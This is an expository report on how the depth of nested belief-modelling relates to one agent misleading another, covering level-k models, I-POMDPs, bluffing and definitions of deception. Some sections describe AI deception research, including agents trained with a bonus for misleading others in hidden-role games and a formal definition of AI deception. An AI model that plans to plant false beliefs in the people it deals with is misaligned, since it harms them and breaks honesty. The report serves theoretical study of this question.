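# Depth of recursive theory of mind and which agents can mislead which

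## Beliefs about beliefs, and how their depth is counted

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to another agent and use them to predict its behaviour. It becomes recursive when one of those beliefs is itself about somebody's mind. Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, give the example of house buyers who pretend to be lukewarm, hoping for a lower price, and sellers who refuse to budge. The pretence makes sense only if the buyer expects the seller to treat enthusiasm as a sign of willingness to pay, and refusing to budge makes sense if the seller expects the pretence.

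Depth is the number of models of agents nested inside one another in an agent's reasoning. The question is whether an agent that nests more deeply can reliably mislead one that nests less deeply. Misleading means, roughly, causing a false belief that the other agent then acts on to the misleader's benefit. An agent can predict another's behavior well, or profit from it, without misleading anyone. For example, a buyer may foresee the seller's lowest price exactly and still pay it, or may get a bargain by waiting until the seller needs the money.

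Psychologists count the depth of nested beliefs in orders. At zero order, a house buyer notices that the asking price has dropped every month and expects another drop, without considering what the seller thinks or wants. At first order, the buyer believes that the seller wants a quick sale. At second order, the buyer believes that the seller thinks the buyer loves the house. At third order, the buyer believes that the seller thinks the buyer knows the seller wants a quick sale.

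Part of the interest in depth and deception comes from the study of primates. In 1988 Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten gave the name "Machiavellian intelligence" to the hypothesis that the difficulties of living in a social group did much to drive the evolution of intelligence. Alison Jolly and Nicholas Humphrey had made similar proposals in 1966 and 1976. Byrne (2018), in *Machiavellian Intelligence retrospective*, insists that the hypothesis covers friendship, reconciliation and alliances as much as deceit, although the name suggests scheming. *Neocortex size predicts deception rate in primates* provides some support for the role of deceit. After a correction for how much field workers had observed each species, neocortex volume predicted how much a species used deception, while group size had no significant effect.

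A large neocortex is not the same as a deep theory of mind, though. Byrne describes a young monkey that screams when it sees an adult monopolising good food. Its mother, who outranks the adult, rushes over and drives the adult away, and the young monkey gets the food. In his view, most such records require only a good memory for social facts and the ability to learn a trick from a few lucky coincidences. He also concedes that the hypothesis fails to predict which animals can represent other minds, at least when group size is used to measure social complexity. Great apes apparently can, yet several monkey species live in larger groups than any ape. It is therefore hard to tell how deeply an animal deceiver reasons, or whether that depth contributed to the deception. *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2013) used simulated agents instead,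 because a programmer can fix their depth exactly and then let them compete.

### Games, best responses and equilibrium

In game theory, a game specifies the players, the actions open to each, and the payoff each receives from every combination of actions. A player's best response is the strategy with the highest expected payoff given what that player believes the others will do. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies.

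In *Strategic Thinking*, Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2010) recommend reading Nash equilibrium as an equilibrium in beliefs, in which players are rational and have correct beliefs about one another's strategies. That reading leaves little room for deception. If two players have wholly opposed interests and know each other's preferences, equilibrium requires the listener to ignore any message that does not directly affect the sender's payoff. Yet deceptive messages are common in real conflicts and sometimes succeed, as Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2012) note in *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*. To explain those successes, a model must allow at least one player to be wrong about the other's strategy.

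In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Rock-paper-scissors is the standard example, and in its only Nash equilibrium both players choose each action with probability one third. A player who randomises this way has an expected score of zero against any opponent, however deeply that opponent reasons, but also cannot exploit the opponent's habits. Deeper reasoning can help a player in such a game only when the opponent is predictable.

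In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Bargaining is an example, because both sides want a deal but disagree about which one. Researchers often reduce bargaining to the ultimatum game, in which a sender proposes how to divide some money and the receiver accepts or refuses. If the receiver refuses, both get nothing.

Depth can also help players cooperate. In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a less valuable rabbit alone. The game has two equilibria, one in which both hunt the stag and one in which both hunt rabbits. *Game Theory of Mind* (Yoshida, Dolan and Friston, 2008) simulated this game. Pairs of agents with shallow models of each other settled on rabbits, and pairs with deeper models settled on the stag.

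### Level-k and the cognitive hierarchy

The question also comes from behavioural game theory, the study of how people actually play games. In 1936, John Maynard Keynes compared picking shares to a newspaper contest in which readers guess which faces other readers will judge the prettiest, so a contestant has to anticipate what average opinion expects average opinion to be. In the laboratory version, called the beauty contest game, players choose numbers from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. No guess above 67 is sensible, because the average cannot exceed 100. If everyone sees that, no guess above 45 is sensible, and repeating the argument leads to the equilibrium, where everybody chooses zero. When real groups first play, their average is typically between 20 and 35, according to *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004).

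The level-k model, which grew out of experiments by Rosemarie Nagel and by Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson in the mid-1990s, accounts for such results by assuming that players stop reasoning after a limited number of steps. Level-0 players don't reason strategically. A level-1 player best-responds to level 0, a level-2 player best-responds to level 1, and so on. If level-0 players in the beauty contest choose at random, their average is 50. In a large group, level-1 players then guess about 33, level-2 players about 22 and level-3 players about 15.

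Much depends on what one assumes about level 0, although Crawford and colleagues note that estimates of its frequency are usually zero or small. It therefore exists mainly in what level 1 believes about other people, and in what level 2 believes about level 1's beliefs. In guessing games, researchers usually assume that level 0 chooses at random. In games with messages, they instead assume that a level-0 sender tells the truth and a level-0 receiver believes what he hears. Lying then appears at level 1 whenever interests conflict, because a level-1 sender expects to be believed and can gain by lying.

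The cognitive hierarchy of Camerer and colleagues changes one thing. A player at level k best-responds to a mixture of all the lower levels, weighted by how common they are. To say how common, the model needs a distribution of levels, and the argument for the one they chose is that each further step of thinking makes heavier demands on working memory. They therefore let the ratio of level-k players to level-(k−1) players shrink in proportion to 1/k, which yields the Poisson distribution:

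f(k) = e^(−τ) τ^k / k!

Here f(k) is the share of players at level k, and the single parameter τ is the average number of steps. At τ = 1.5, about 22% of players are at level 0, 33% at level 1, 25% at level 2, 13% at level 3, 5% at level 4 and 2% at deeper levels.

These shares change the guesses of deeper players. A level-2 player considers only levels 0 and 1, so it rescales their shares from 22% and 33% to 40% and 60%. In the beauty contest, it then expects an average of 40 and guesses about 27, compared with 22 in the level-k model. A level-3 player guesses about 24, compared with 15. The average guess across all levels is between 33 and 34, near the top of the range that experiments typically produce.

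A good deal of data supports the choice of 1.5. Camerer and colleagues found a median τ of 1.61 across 24 sets of beauty contest results, and values between 1 and 2 accounted for behaviour in nearly 100 games. The Poisson shape is used more for convenience. In four of the five data sets they checked, it fitted almost as well as a version that estimates each level's share separately, but Crawford and colleagues report other applications in which it seems too restrictive. The 22% at level 0 may also overstate how many players choose at random. The cognitive hierarchy model assumes that deeper players make no mistakes, so it can account for errors only through the random players at level 0. Level-k models usually allow errors at every level and need few or no random players.

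In both models, players give no probability to an opponent who thinks as deeply as they do or more deeply, which is important for deception. A level-k player is certain that everyone else is exactly one step shallower, while a player in the cognitive hierarchy has accurate beliefs about the proportions of shallower players. Camerer and colleagues justify leaving out equal and deeper opponents on the grounds that people are overconfident and tend to overrate their skill relative to others.

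### Planning with nested beliefs

Both models describe a player's first response to an unfamiliar game, and neither includes players who revise their beliefs after watching an opponent move. But feigned disinterest, if it works at all, works by changing the seller's beliefs over the course of a negotiation. Researchers usually model this kind of change with the interactive partially observable Markov decision process (I-POMDP), which Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011) set out in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*.

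In an ordinary POMDP, a single agent cannot see the state of the world directly. It assigns probabilities to the possible states, updates them after every observation, and chooses the action with the highest expected long-run reward. In the standard example, the agent faces two doors. Opening the one with a prize behind it gives a reward of 10, and opening the one with a tiger behind it gives −100. The agent can also listen for a growl, which gives a reward of −1, and it locates the growl correctly 85% of the time. Suppose that a second agent can open doors too, and that the tiger's position is randomized again after any door opens. Two growls from the left are now weaker evidence that the tiger is there, because it may have moved between them. In an ordinary POMDP, the first agent models the second as noise, for instance as a fixed 10% chance each turn that a given door opens. In an I-POMDP,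 it assigns probabilities to pairs, each consisting of a state of the world and a model of the other agent, so it can work out when the other agent is likely to have heard enough growls to risk opening a door.

The candidate models are either subintentional or intentional. Subintentional models contain no beliefs or goals. One of them, from fictitious play, predicts an opponent's actions from the frequencies of its past actions. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) traces fictitious play back to 1951. Intentional models represent the other agent as having preferences and beliefs and choosing rationally. Those beliefs may be about models of the first agent, which produces the nesting.

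After each round the agent weighs every candidate model by how well it predicted what the other agent did, allows for the way the other's own beliefs will have shifted in the meantime, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If the only uncertainty concerns the opponent, and its actions are visible, the update used by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), in *ℵ-IPOMDP*, comes down in simplified notation to:

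b′(θ′) ∝ Σ_θ b(θ) × P(a | θ, m) × P(θ′ | θ, m)

Here θ is a possible type of opponent, meaning its preferences and beliefs, and θ′ is that type after its beliefs have changed. b and b′ are the old and new probabilities, a is the opponent's action, and m is the agent's own move. Computing P(a | θ, m) means solving the opponent's decision problem from the opponent's point of view, including the opponent's own, shallower version of the same update.

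An invented example shows the bottom of this recursion, where the types hold no beliefs and the last factor drops out. A seller thinks a buyer is equally likely to be keen or lukewarm, and expects a keen buyer to ask for a second viewing 80% of the time and a lukewarm one 20% of the time. When the buyer does not ask, the seller's probability that the buyer is keen falls from 50% to 20%. A buyer whose model of the seller includes this arithmetic knows in advance that not asking will make the seller think the buyer is probably lukewarm.

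Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi assume that no agent can directly observe or alter another's model. One agent can change another's beliefs only by changing something the other observes, so any deception depends on what the victim infers from its observations.

The nesting also has to stop at some level, because infinitely nested beliefs are not computable in general. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi start from level 0, an agent that treats everyone else as noise. A level-1 agent holds probabilities over level-0 and subintentional models, a level-2 agent over models up to level 1, and so on. With M candidate models at each level, an agent at level l has to solve on the order of M^l ordinary POMDPs. With ten candidates, a level-3 agent has to solve about a thousand.

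### Why the labels do not line up

All of these schemes have a lowest level, but they define and number it differently. Level 0 in the economists' models is non-strategic and often purely random. Both papers by Alon and colleagues start at level −1, with a reactive agent that responds to events without modelling anyone. The later paper labels this level DoM(−1), for depth of mentalising, and the earlier one labels it ToM(−1).

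A reactive agent can still pursue goals. In the earlier paper, a ToM(−1) buyer weighs how much it likes an apple or an orange against the walk to each, and picks the better option without considering that a seller is watching. The ToM(0) seller infers the buyer's tastes from that choice and sets later prices accordingly. A ToM(1) buyer chooses with the seller's inference in mind, a ToM(2) seller allows for this, and the series ends with a ToM(3) buyer. As Alon and colleagues point out, each agent models only the agent one level below it, as in level-k models and unlike in the cognitive hierarchy model.

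In the model of de Weerd and colleagues, a zero-order agent learns its opponent's habits but attributes no goals to the opponent. If it expects rock with probability 0.5, paper with 0.3 and scissors with 0.2, it calculates expected payoffs of −0.1 for rock, 0.3 for paper and −0.2 for scissors, and plays paper. A first-order agent puts itself in the opponent's place. If it has mostly played paper, it expects an opponent who has noticed this to play scissors, so it plays rock. Agents in this model also keep their lower-order predictions and can fall back on them, which a level-k player cannot do because it is committed to a single picture of the opponent.

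The rows below match agents by what they model.

| What the agent models | Level-k and cognitive hierarchy | I-POMDP strategy level | DoM or ToM counted from −1 | Groningen order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody: it randomises or reacts | 0 | Subintentional model | −1 | No label |
| Another agent's behaviour, with no model of anyone inside that agent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| An agent that forecasts others | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
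| An agent that models a forecaster | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Yoshida and colleagues use another count, in which a first-order policy ignores the other player's goals, so their numbers are one higher than the Groningen ones. From here on, this report uses each study's own label and translates it wherever the number alone could mislead.

The matches are rough even within a row. A DoM(0) agent infers what its opponent wants, which a psychologist would count as first-order theory of mind, while the Groningen zero-order agent in the same row attributes no desires to anyone. The well-known average of 1.5 steps of thinking can be misread in the same way. It lies between levels 1 and 2 of the cognitive hierarchy, and therefore between zero-order and first-order theory of mind on the Groningen scale.

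## What counts as misleading another agent

One agent misleads another when it acts in a way that gives the other a false belief, or prolongs one the other would have dropped, and the other then behaves differently to the first agent's benefit. For example, a keen house buyer who never asks for a second viewing misleads the seller if the seller thinks he has little interest and cuts the price. If the seller thinks this but holds the price, the buyer has not misled the seller in this sense, because he gained nothing from the false belief.

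Causing a false belief by accident does not count as misleading. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians". She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul thinks she means C. S. Lewis. Even if Steffi is glad of the larger audience, she has not misled Paul in the relevant sense, because that benefit played no part in her choice of words. An agent misleads another only if the benefit of doing so helps explain why it acts as it does, whether it planned the act, learned it or inherited it.

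Many philosophers use a more demanding, traditional definition, on which to deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. Requiring intention would prejudge how much theory of mind deception takes, since an agent can intend to change a belief only if it attributes beliefs to others. The traditional definition is wider in one respect, because it does not require the deceiver to benefit and so covers comforting lies to the dying. A refinement worth keeping is that the false belief must rest on evidence the deceiver supplied. Someone who writes a book purporting to prove that there are vampires in England deceives Ben if he reads it and believes it, but someone who gives him the same belief by operating on his brain does not.

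### Outguessing, hiding and earning more

A rock-paper-scissors player who foresees paper and throws scissors wins by predicting the opponent, not by misleading them. The loser may have expected a different throw, but the winner did nothing to create that expectation, and it lasts only until the hands open. A loser who gave each throw a probability of one third didn't even have a false belief. But a winner who throws rock four times so that the opponent will expect a fifth does mislead them, because the earlier throws created the belief.

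Hiding information is harder to separate from misleading. Alon and colleagues (2023) describe both faking confidence with a bad hand and keeping the same expression whatever the cards as ways to deceive at poker. An opponent who knows that the expression never changes learns nothing from it, so it leaves him ignorant without giving him a false belief. The encyclopedia similarly distinguishes not knowing the capital of Estonia from wrongly believing it is Riga.

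*Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) calls a message deceptive if it leaves the receiver further from the truth than some other message the sender could have sent. If the receiver's beliefs don't depend on the message, nothing the sender does is deceptive, so a poker face isn't deceptive when the opponent learns nothing from it. But if the opponent thinks that players with good hands can't help smiling, a blank face over a good hand misleads him into thinking the hand is poor. Sobel's definition is too broad for this report because it also counts a sender as deceptive if they could have proved the whole truth but reveal only part of it, even when the receiver ends up better informed than before.

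An agent can also profit from another without changing its beliefs. In *ℵ-IPOMDP*, Alon and colleagues imagine a trickster who puts a coin attached to a rod into a vending machine and pulls it out once the can drops. They call this manipulation, and treat deception as manipulation that works by planting false beliefs. But they also call it deception when a bargainer refuses low offers until a reactive opponent raises them, though they put the opponent's "false-beliefs" and "mind" in quotation marks. A reactive agent doesn't model other agents, so this looks more like ordinary hard bargaining.

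### A bluff, a feint, a double bluff and camouflage

Sobel defines a bluff as an action or message that deceives in order to benefit the sender, which is close to the definition of misleading above. A poker player who raises on a weak hand has misled an opponent who folds because he thinks the hand is strong, but if the opponent calls, the player has only tried to mislead him.

Unlike lying, misleading someone doesn't require a statement, only an action that the victim will interpret, such as a feint. In Kant's example, a man who wants to catch a thief packs a bag as though for a holiday. The thief sees it, expects an empty house and walks into the trap. Lies can also fail to mislead, as when sellers exaggerate a product's quality and buyers discount the claim by the right amount.

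The third case comes from a joke about two travellers on a train from Moscow. Pavel says he is going to Pinsk. Trofim calls him a liar, because he thinks Pavel said Pinsk to make him believe Minsk, when Pavel is in fact going to Pinsk. If Trofim had stopped one step earlier and concluded that Pavel was going to Minsk, Pavel would have misled him with a true statement. The same words would have informed a trusting passenger. Whether a message misleads therefore depends on what the listener infers from it, and a sender has to predict that inference to choose the right message.

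Camouflage is hard to classify. A moth that a bird overlooks on a tree trunk has only hidden, but if the bird looks straight at the moth, takes it for bark and flies on, something like a false belief has saved the moth's life, even though the moth planned nothing. *The Information in Emotion Communication* (2020) describes a problem with definitions based on intention, which imply that animals without advanced cognition cannot deceive, although deception seems common throughout the animal kingdom. The philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed instead that deception is misinformation that benefits the sender at the receiver's expense. The moth meets that definition without any theory of mind. It also meets the definition of misleading, if we credit the bird with beliefs.

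### Four conditions, one of them about depth

Alon and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed definition in the literature on recursive modelling. It consists of four conditions, which they regard as necessary.

The deceptive policy must have at least as high an expected value for the deceiver as any other policy available to it, given what it believes about the victim.

The victim must hold a false belief. For some stretch of the interaction, it must put at least as much probability on a wrong type as on the true one:

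P(θ* | h) ≥ P(θ† | h)

Here θ† is the deceiver's true type, θ* is a wrong type and h is the history of play so far. The false belief may be nested. For example, an enemy can pose as a friend and also convince the victim that it believes the victim is a friend. The inequality doesn't require the deceiver to have caused the false belief. If a seller starts out 80% sure that buyers are lukewarm, the inequality holds before a keen buyer has done anything. Comparing the message sent with the other messages available, as Sobel does, would fix this.

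The false belief must also change what the victim does and leave the victim worse off. Alon and colleagues measure this loss as regret, the difference between what the victim earns and what it would have earned with enough depth to see through the bluff. This requirement is stricter than the definition of misleading, which requires one side to benefit but doesn't require the other to lose.

Finally, the deceiver must be deeper than the victim (DoM(deceiver) > DoM(victim)). The argument is that deception lasts only while the victim is unaware of it, and a victim who can model only shallower agents cannot interpret a deeper agent's behaviour as deceptive.

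This last condition makes part of the claim about depth true by definition. If only a deeper agent can count as a deceiver, a survey will find that every deceiver was deeper than its victim, but this won't be evidence for the claim. We can still test the converse, whether a deeper agent can bring about the gain, the false belief and the harmful change in behaviour. The argument for the condition also conflates two reasons why a victim may fail to notice deception. It may be unable to represent the deceiver's reasoning, or it may simply be unable to see the deceiver's cards.

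It is fairer to read the condition as a choice of which cases to study. Alon and colleagues contrast their case with work by Oey and colleagues, in which agents know that others may lie and have to judge whether they are lying. Theorists often narrow a problem by assumption, which causes trouble only if someone later cites the assumption as a finding. For example, *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020), which models preferences evolving together with the ability to misrepresent them, openly assumes a very powerful form of deception because the assumption yields sharp results.

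### Bluffing between equals

Poker shows why the depth condition cannot be part of a general definition. Suppose two players have put a total of $2 in the pot. One looks at his hand, which is equally likely to be a certain winner or a certain loser, and may then bet another $2. In equilibrium he always bets the winner and bets the loser half the time, so a third of his bets are bluffs. The other player knows this and calls half the time. A bluff then breaks even, because it wins $2 when the opponent folds and loses $2 when he calls. Calling also breaks even, because it loses $2 two times in three and wins $4 one time in three.

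A bluff in this game raises the opponent's estimate of the chance that the bettor has a winning hand from 1/2 to 2/3, whereas not betting would have cut it to zero. If the opponent folds, he gives up a pot he would have won. The bluffer thus gains from a false belief that leads the opponent to act at his own cost, but neither player has out-thought the other, because each is best-responding to the other's actual strategy. Sobel finds this typical of zero-sum games in which one player has private information, the other sees his actions, and equilibrium requires them to randomise. Crawford and colleagues' point that enemies ignore each other's messages in equilibrium doesn't apply here, because a bet costs money.

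One can object that a player who knows the odds is not deceived. The essay *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* discusses a similar case, in which a predator lures its prey by copying their flashing mating signal. One could say that the flashes now mean "mate or predator", so prey that respond to them make no mistake. Don Fallis and Peter Lewis accept this and conclude that the predator's signal is sneaky but not deceptive.

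The objection no longer holds once we separate a player's belief about how his opponent plays from his belief about which cards his opponent holds. The poker player who folds is right about the first and wrong about the second. In Sobel's terms, his belief about the cards is rational, meaning statistically correct given the opponent's strategy, but inaccurate. Such errors cancel out over many hands, so equally matched players can mislead each other in a single hand but not on average. A player who underestimates how often his opponent bluffs, thinking that only one bet in ten is a bluff, will keep folding too often. If depth gives a misleader an advantage, it should show up in lasting errors like this.

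Ward and colleagues' definition of deception, developed for AI systems, does not refer to depth of recursive theory of mind. As restated in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023), S deceives T about a proposition if S intentionally causes T's decision, T has a false belief about the proposition, and S does not believe the proposition. Belief and intention are both defined by behaviour. T believes a proposition if T acts as though it had observed the proposition to be true, and would have acted differently on observing it to be false. S intends an outcome if S would have been content with another policy in a world where the outcome was certain anyway.

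Their example is a war game. A defender is strong with probability 0.9, and either defends or retreats. The attacker sees the move but not the defender's type, and scores 1 for attacking a weak defender or sparing a strong one. The defender scores 2 for escaping attack, plus 1 for the move that suits its type, which is to defend if strong and retreat if weak. In equilibrium the defender always defends, and the attacker attacks only if it sees a retreat. A weak defender therefore scores 2, compared with 1 for an honest retreat. It also passes the test for intention, because it would rather retreat and score 3 if the attacker were certain to hold back. So a weak defender deceives the attacker, although the equilibrium involves no difference in depth of theory of mind.

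The attacker starts this game 90% sure that it faces a strong defender, and nothing it sees changes that. The definition counts the attacker as believing that the defender is strong, when it is only taking a calculated risk.

### How little depth is enough

Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems*, also do without a depth gap, but they require the deceiver to model its target. They define deception as an intention to make another agent believe something the deceiver thinks is false, in order to achieve a further goal. Their deceiver, Donald, considers an answer, assumes that the interrogator, Ivan, will believe it, and checks whether Ivan would then draw the conclusion Donald wants, given Ivan's other beliefs. He estimates his chance of success by multiplying two probabilities, his estimate of Ivan's trust and his confidence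 in his model of Ivan. If these are 0.8 and 0.7, the result is 0.56, so Donald attempts the deception if he is reckless (threshold 0.25) but stays honest if he is cautious (threshold 0.75). Ivan can also have a model of Donald.

On this account, misleading requires at least a model of another agent's inference, which is first-order theory of mind on the Groningen scale and DoM(1) in Alon and colleagues' count. Top, Verbrugge and de Weerd (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations*. They define a liar as someone who says something he believes is false, intending someone else to believe it. An agent of order zero can reason only about behaviour and facts, so it cannot form that intention. A double bluff seems to need a higher order. If Pavel reasons that Trofim expects a lie because Trofim thinks Pavel takes him for a trusting listener,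 Pavel is at DoM(3). But if Pavel has only noticed that Trofim believes the opposite of whatever he hears, a first-order model is enough.

An agent without a model of its target can still mislead it through a habit that persists because it works, like the trick Byrne's young monkey could have learned from a few lucky coincidences. Sarkadi and colleagues overlook such habits when they argue that, without a model of the target, a false belief could be the result of some random action. Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022), in *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, produced such a habit in software. In their game, a red team hunts a general whom a blue team is trying to rescue, and blue players cannot see who belongs to which team. During training, red agents received a bonus of −log ρ for each action, where ρ is the factor by which the action would multiply the probability another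 player assigned to the agent's true role. An action that halved that probability added about 0.69 to the agent's reward, and one that doubled it reduced its reward by the same amount. The bonus made red agents better both at deceiving others and at the game.

To calculate it, each agent used a module that predicted what the others would infer. The designers discarded this module after training, so the finished agent acts on its own observations alone, with no explicit step for predicting what others will believe. Those predictions shaped the agent's behaviour during training, and the policy network may have kept some trace of them, but the agent could mislead others in play without the module. Alon and colleagues (2023) call deception learned by trial and error model-free, and remark that systems of this kind are sometimes easy to trick themselves.

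An agent can mislead another without any theory of mind, but planning to mislead requires at least a model of how the target draws inferences. That model probably matters most in new situations, where the agent has no earlier successes from which to form a habit.

### Measuring it

The simulations of deeper and shallower agents rely on a few numbers, each of which captures only part of misleading. Mutual information measures how much an agent's actions reveal about its preferences. With r for preferences and a for actions, it is:

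I(r; a) = Σ p(r, a) log₂ [p(r, a) / (p(r) p(a))]

The size of the observer's belief update is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between its beliefs after and before the action:

D = Σ p(r | a) log₂ [p(r | a) / p(r)]

Both are measured in bits here and can be calculated for the seller in the earlier example. The seller expects equal numbers of keen and lukewarm buyers, and expects 80% of the keen buyers and 20% of the lukewarm ones to ask for a second viewing. In each row below, a buyer does not ask.

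| Situation | Mutual information | Seller's update | Seller's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers behave as the seller expects, and this one is lukewarm | 0.28 | 0.28 | Moves towards the truth |
| No buyer ever asks, the seller doesn't know this, and this one is keen | 0 | 0.28 | Moves away from the truth |
| No buyer ever asks, and the seller knows it | 0 | 0 | Stays where it was |

Mutual information is zero in the last two rows, so it does not distinguish a misleading buyer from one who merely gives nothing away. The update is the same in the first two rows, so it measures how much the seller believes the signal, whether or not that belief is warranted. A low value suggests the seller is sceptical. Alon and colleagues measure how wrong the seller is with another KL divergence, between the buyer's actual behaviour and the behaviour the seller assumes. It is 2.3 bits for the keen buyer in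 the second row, but only 0.3 bits for a lukewarm buyer who also never asks it.

The remaining measure is based on the game's rewards. A victim cannot calculate its own regret because it lacks the necessary depth of recursion, so Alon and colleagues substitute the reward it received minus the reward it expected given its manipulated beliefs. In the war game, the attacker expects 0.9. It gets 0 against a weak defender who stands firm, a shortfall of 0.9, and 1 against a strong one, a surplus of 0.1. These differences average exactly zero over many games, as they should when players understand each other's strategies. A shortfall that persists over many rounds suggests that the victim's model is wrong, though an honest misunderstanding would produce one too.

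The shortfall can also miss a successful deception. Suppose the seller decides that the keen buyer is lukewarm, expects to get $380,000 from him and gets it. The shortfall is zero, but if the buyer would have paid $400,000, the regret is $20,000. Only someone who knows what the buyer really wanted can calculate the regret.

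## The argument that a shallower agent cannot see through a deeper one

Alon and colleagues require a deceiver to be deeper than its victim because they believe that a shallower agent cannot, as a matter of logic, see through a deeper one. Agents with less depth, they write in their 2026 paper, are "doomed to be manipulated" by agents with more. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. An agent of depth k can represent only agents of depth k−1 or less.
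2. A deeper agent can therefore simulate the shallower agent's inferences and choices.
3. The deeper agent can then pick actions that lead those inferences astray.
4. The shallower agent can neither detect this nor protect itself.

If all four premises are true, deeper agents are bound to manipulate shallower ones. The first is true of level-k, cognitive hierarchy and I-POMDP models, but largely because theorists build them that way. The other three hold only under unstated conditions.

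### Why an agent's models stop one level down

In the I-POMDP, the limit is part of the definition. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) defines the states that agent i considers at level l as:

IS(i, l) = S × M(j, l−1)

Here S is the set of physical states and M(j, l−1) is the set of models of the other agent, j, up to level l−1. A level-2 agent therefore assigns zero probability to a level-3 opponent.

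No amount of evidence can lead an agent to a model it gave zero probability, because Bayes' rule only multiplies the probabilities the agent already has. An agent that rules out deeper types will conclude that it faces some shallower type, however badly all the shallower types fit. This is provable, but it isn't specific to depth. A seller who gives zero probability to a buyer being a property developer will likewise keep mistaking developers for ordinary buyers.

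Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi left deeper models off the list to keep their framework computable. An agent that played optimally against everyone would have to model opponents who were modelling it. Suppose A and B are programs that predict each other by simulation. To predict B, A runs a copy of B. To predict A, that copy runs a copy of A, which runs another copy of B, and no copy ever returns an answer. Fixed levels stop the regress because a level-0 copy returns an answer without simulating its opponent.

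Better programming cannot remove the difficulty entirely. Suppose A and B could each predict any opponent's next throw in rock-paper-scissors and always threw whatever beat it. If they played each other, each would have to beat the other, which is impossible, so at least one of their predictions must be wrong. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare this kind of limit to Gödel's incompleteness theorem and to the proof that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop.

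But A and B are equals, and nothing in the example shows which of them will fail. The contradiction also disappears if each randomises, throwing rock, paper and scissors with probability one third, and knows that the other does the same. Both then correctly model an opponent who correctly models them. This is the Nash equilibrium of the game, and it involves no hierarchy.

### A paradox about beliefs, and a limit on computation

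Alon and colleagues claim that modelling a deeper agent would violate principles of logic, and cite Eric Pacuit and Olivier Roy's survey *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015), from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The survey explains a paradox due to Adam Brandenburger and H. Jerome Keisler. In the paradox, Bob's assumption is his strongest belief, the one that implies all his others. Ann believes that Bob assumes that "Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong."

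Suppose Ann believes that Bob assumes that she believes his assumption is wrong. If she does believe it is wrong, then she also believes that she believes this, because players in these models know their own beliefs. She therefore believes that Bob's assumption is right, which is a contradiction. If she does not believe it is wrong, then she believes that she does not, so she thinks Bob is assuming something false. That means she does believe his assumption is wrong, which is again a contradiction. No consistent model can therefore include Ann's belief about what Bob assumes.

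Brandenburger and Keisler turned the paradox into a theorem about what a model of two players' beliefs can contain. In any such model, there is at least one statement about a player's possible beliefs that can be expressed in first-order logic, the standard formal language for statements about "all" and "some", but that the other player does not assume in any possible state of mind.

The theorem shows that every model leaves out some beliefs, but not that these are the beliefs of deeper agents, and it restricts a deep Ann as much as a shallow one. The same survey also reports a contrasting result from Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir, who showed in 1985 that when beliefs are probabilities, as they are in an I-POMDP, there is a universal model that contains all the others. Each player in this model has beliefs about the other's action, about the other's beliefs, and so on without end.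 There is no such universal model for knowledge, as opposed to probabilistic belief.

A few numbers can specify an infinite hierarchy of beliefs. In one of the survey's examples, Ann chooses up or down and Bob, who might be either of two types, chooses left or right. Ann assigns probability 0.5 to the first type playing left, 0.4 to the second type playing left and 0.1 to the second type playing right. Bob's first type is certain that Ann will choose up, while his second type assigns that choice a probability of only 0.2. Ann is therefore 90% sure that Bob will play left, and she thinks he is equally likely to be certain of up or to consider it improbable. The same numbers determine her beliefs at every higher order. Two agents can therefore have unlimited depth and still represent each other, as the evenly matched poker players implicitly do, and the obstacle to endless nesting is computation.

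The third result that Alon and colleagues rely on comes from Zame and Nachbar (1996). *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* studies repeated games in which later payoffs count for less. It compares finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of internal states, with Turing machines, which are idealised computers with unlimited memory. Every strategy that an automaton can play has a best response that an automaton can also play. A Turing machine can always find that response, though an automaton may not be able to. But in a large class of games, including the repeated prisoner's dilemma, some strategies that a Turing machine can play have no best response that any Turing machine can play.

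The result for automata gives the argument some support, because it describes an advantage of a more powerful reasoner over a simpler one. The result for Turing machines limits every computable agent, including the deepest. Neither result ranks agents by how many models they nest. Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, finds that learning to predict an opponent can conflict with playing optimally against him. This related problem requires no difference in depth. It makes sense, since a player who acts on a new prediction changes the behaviour that the opponent is trying to predict.

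These theorems rule out an agent that can do everything, but they do not show that agents form a hierarchy in which each can see through only those below it. That hierarchy is a reasonable modelling choice. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi draw from it the mild conclusion that agents at a given level "could fail to predict" a more sophisticated opponent. They add that other researchers' results strongly suggest that approximately optimal play is achievable, although it is unclear whether those results apply to I-POMDPs.

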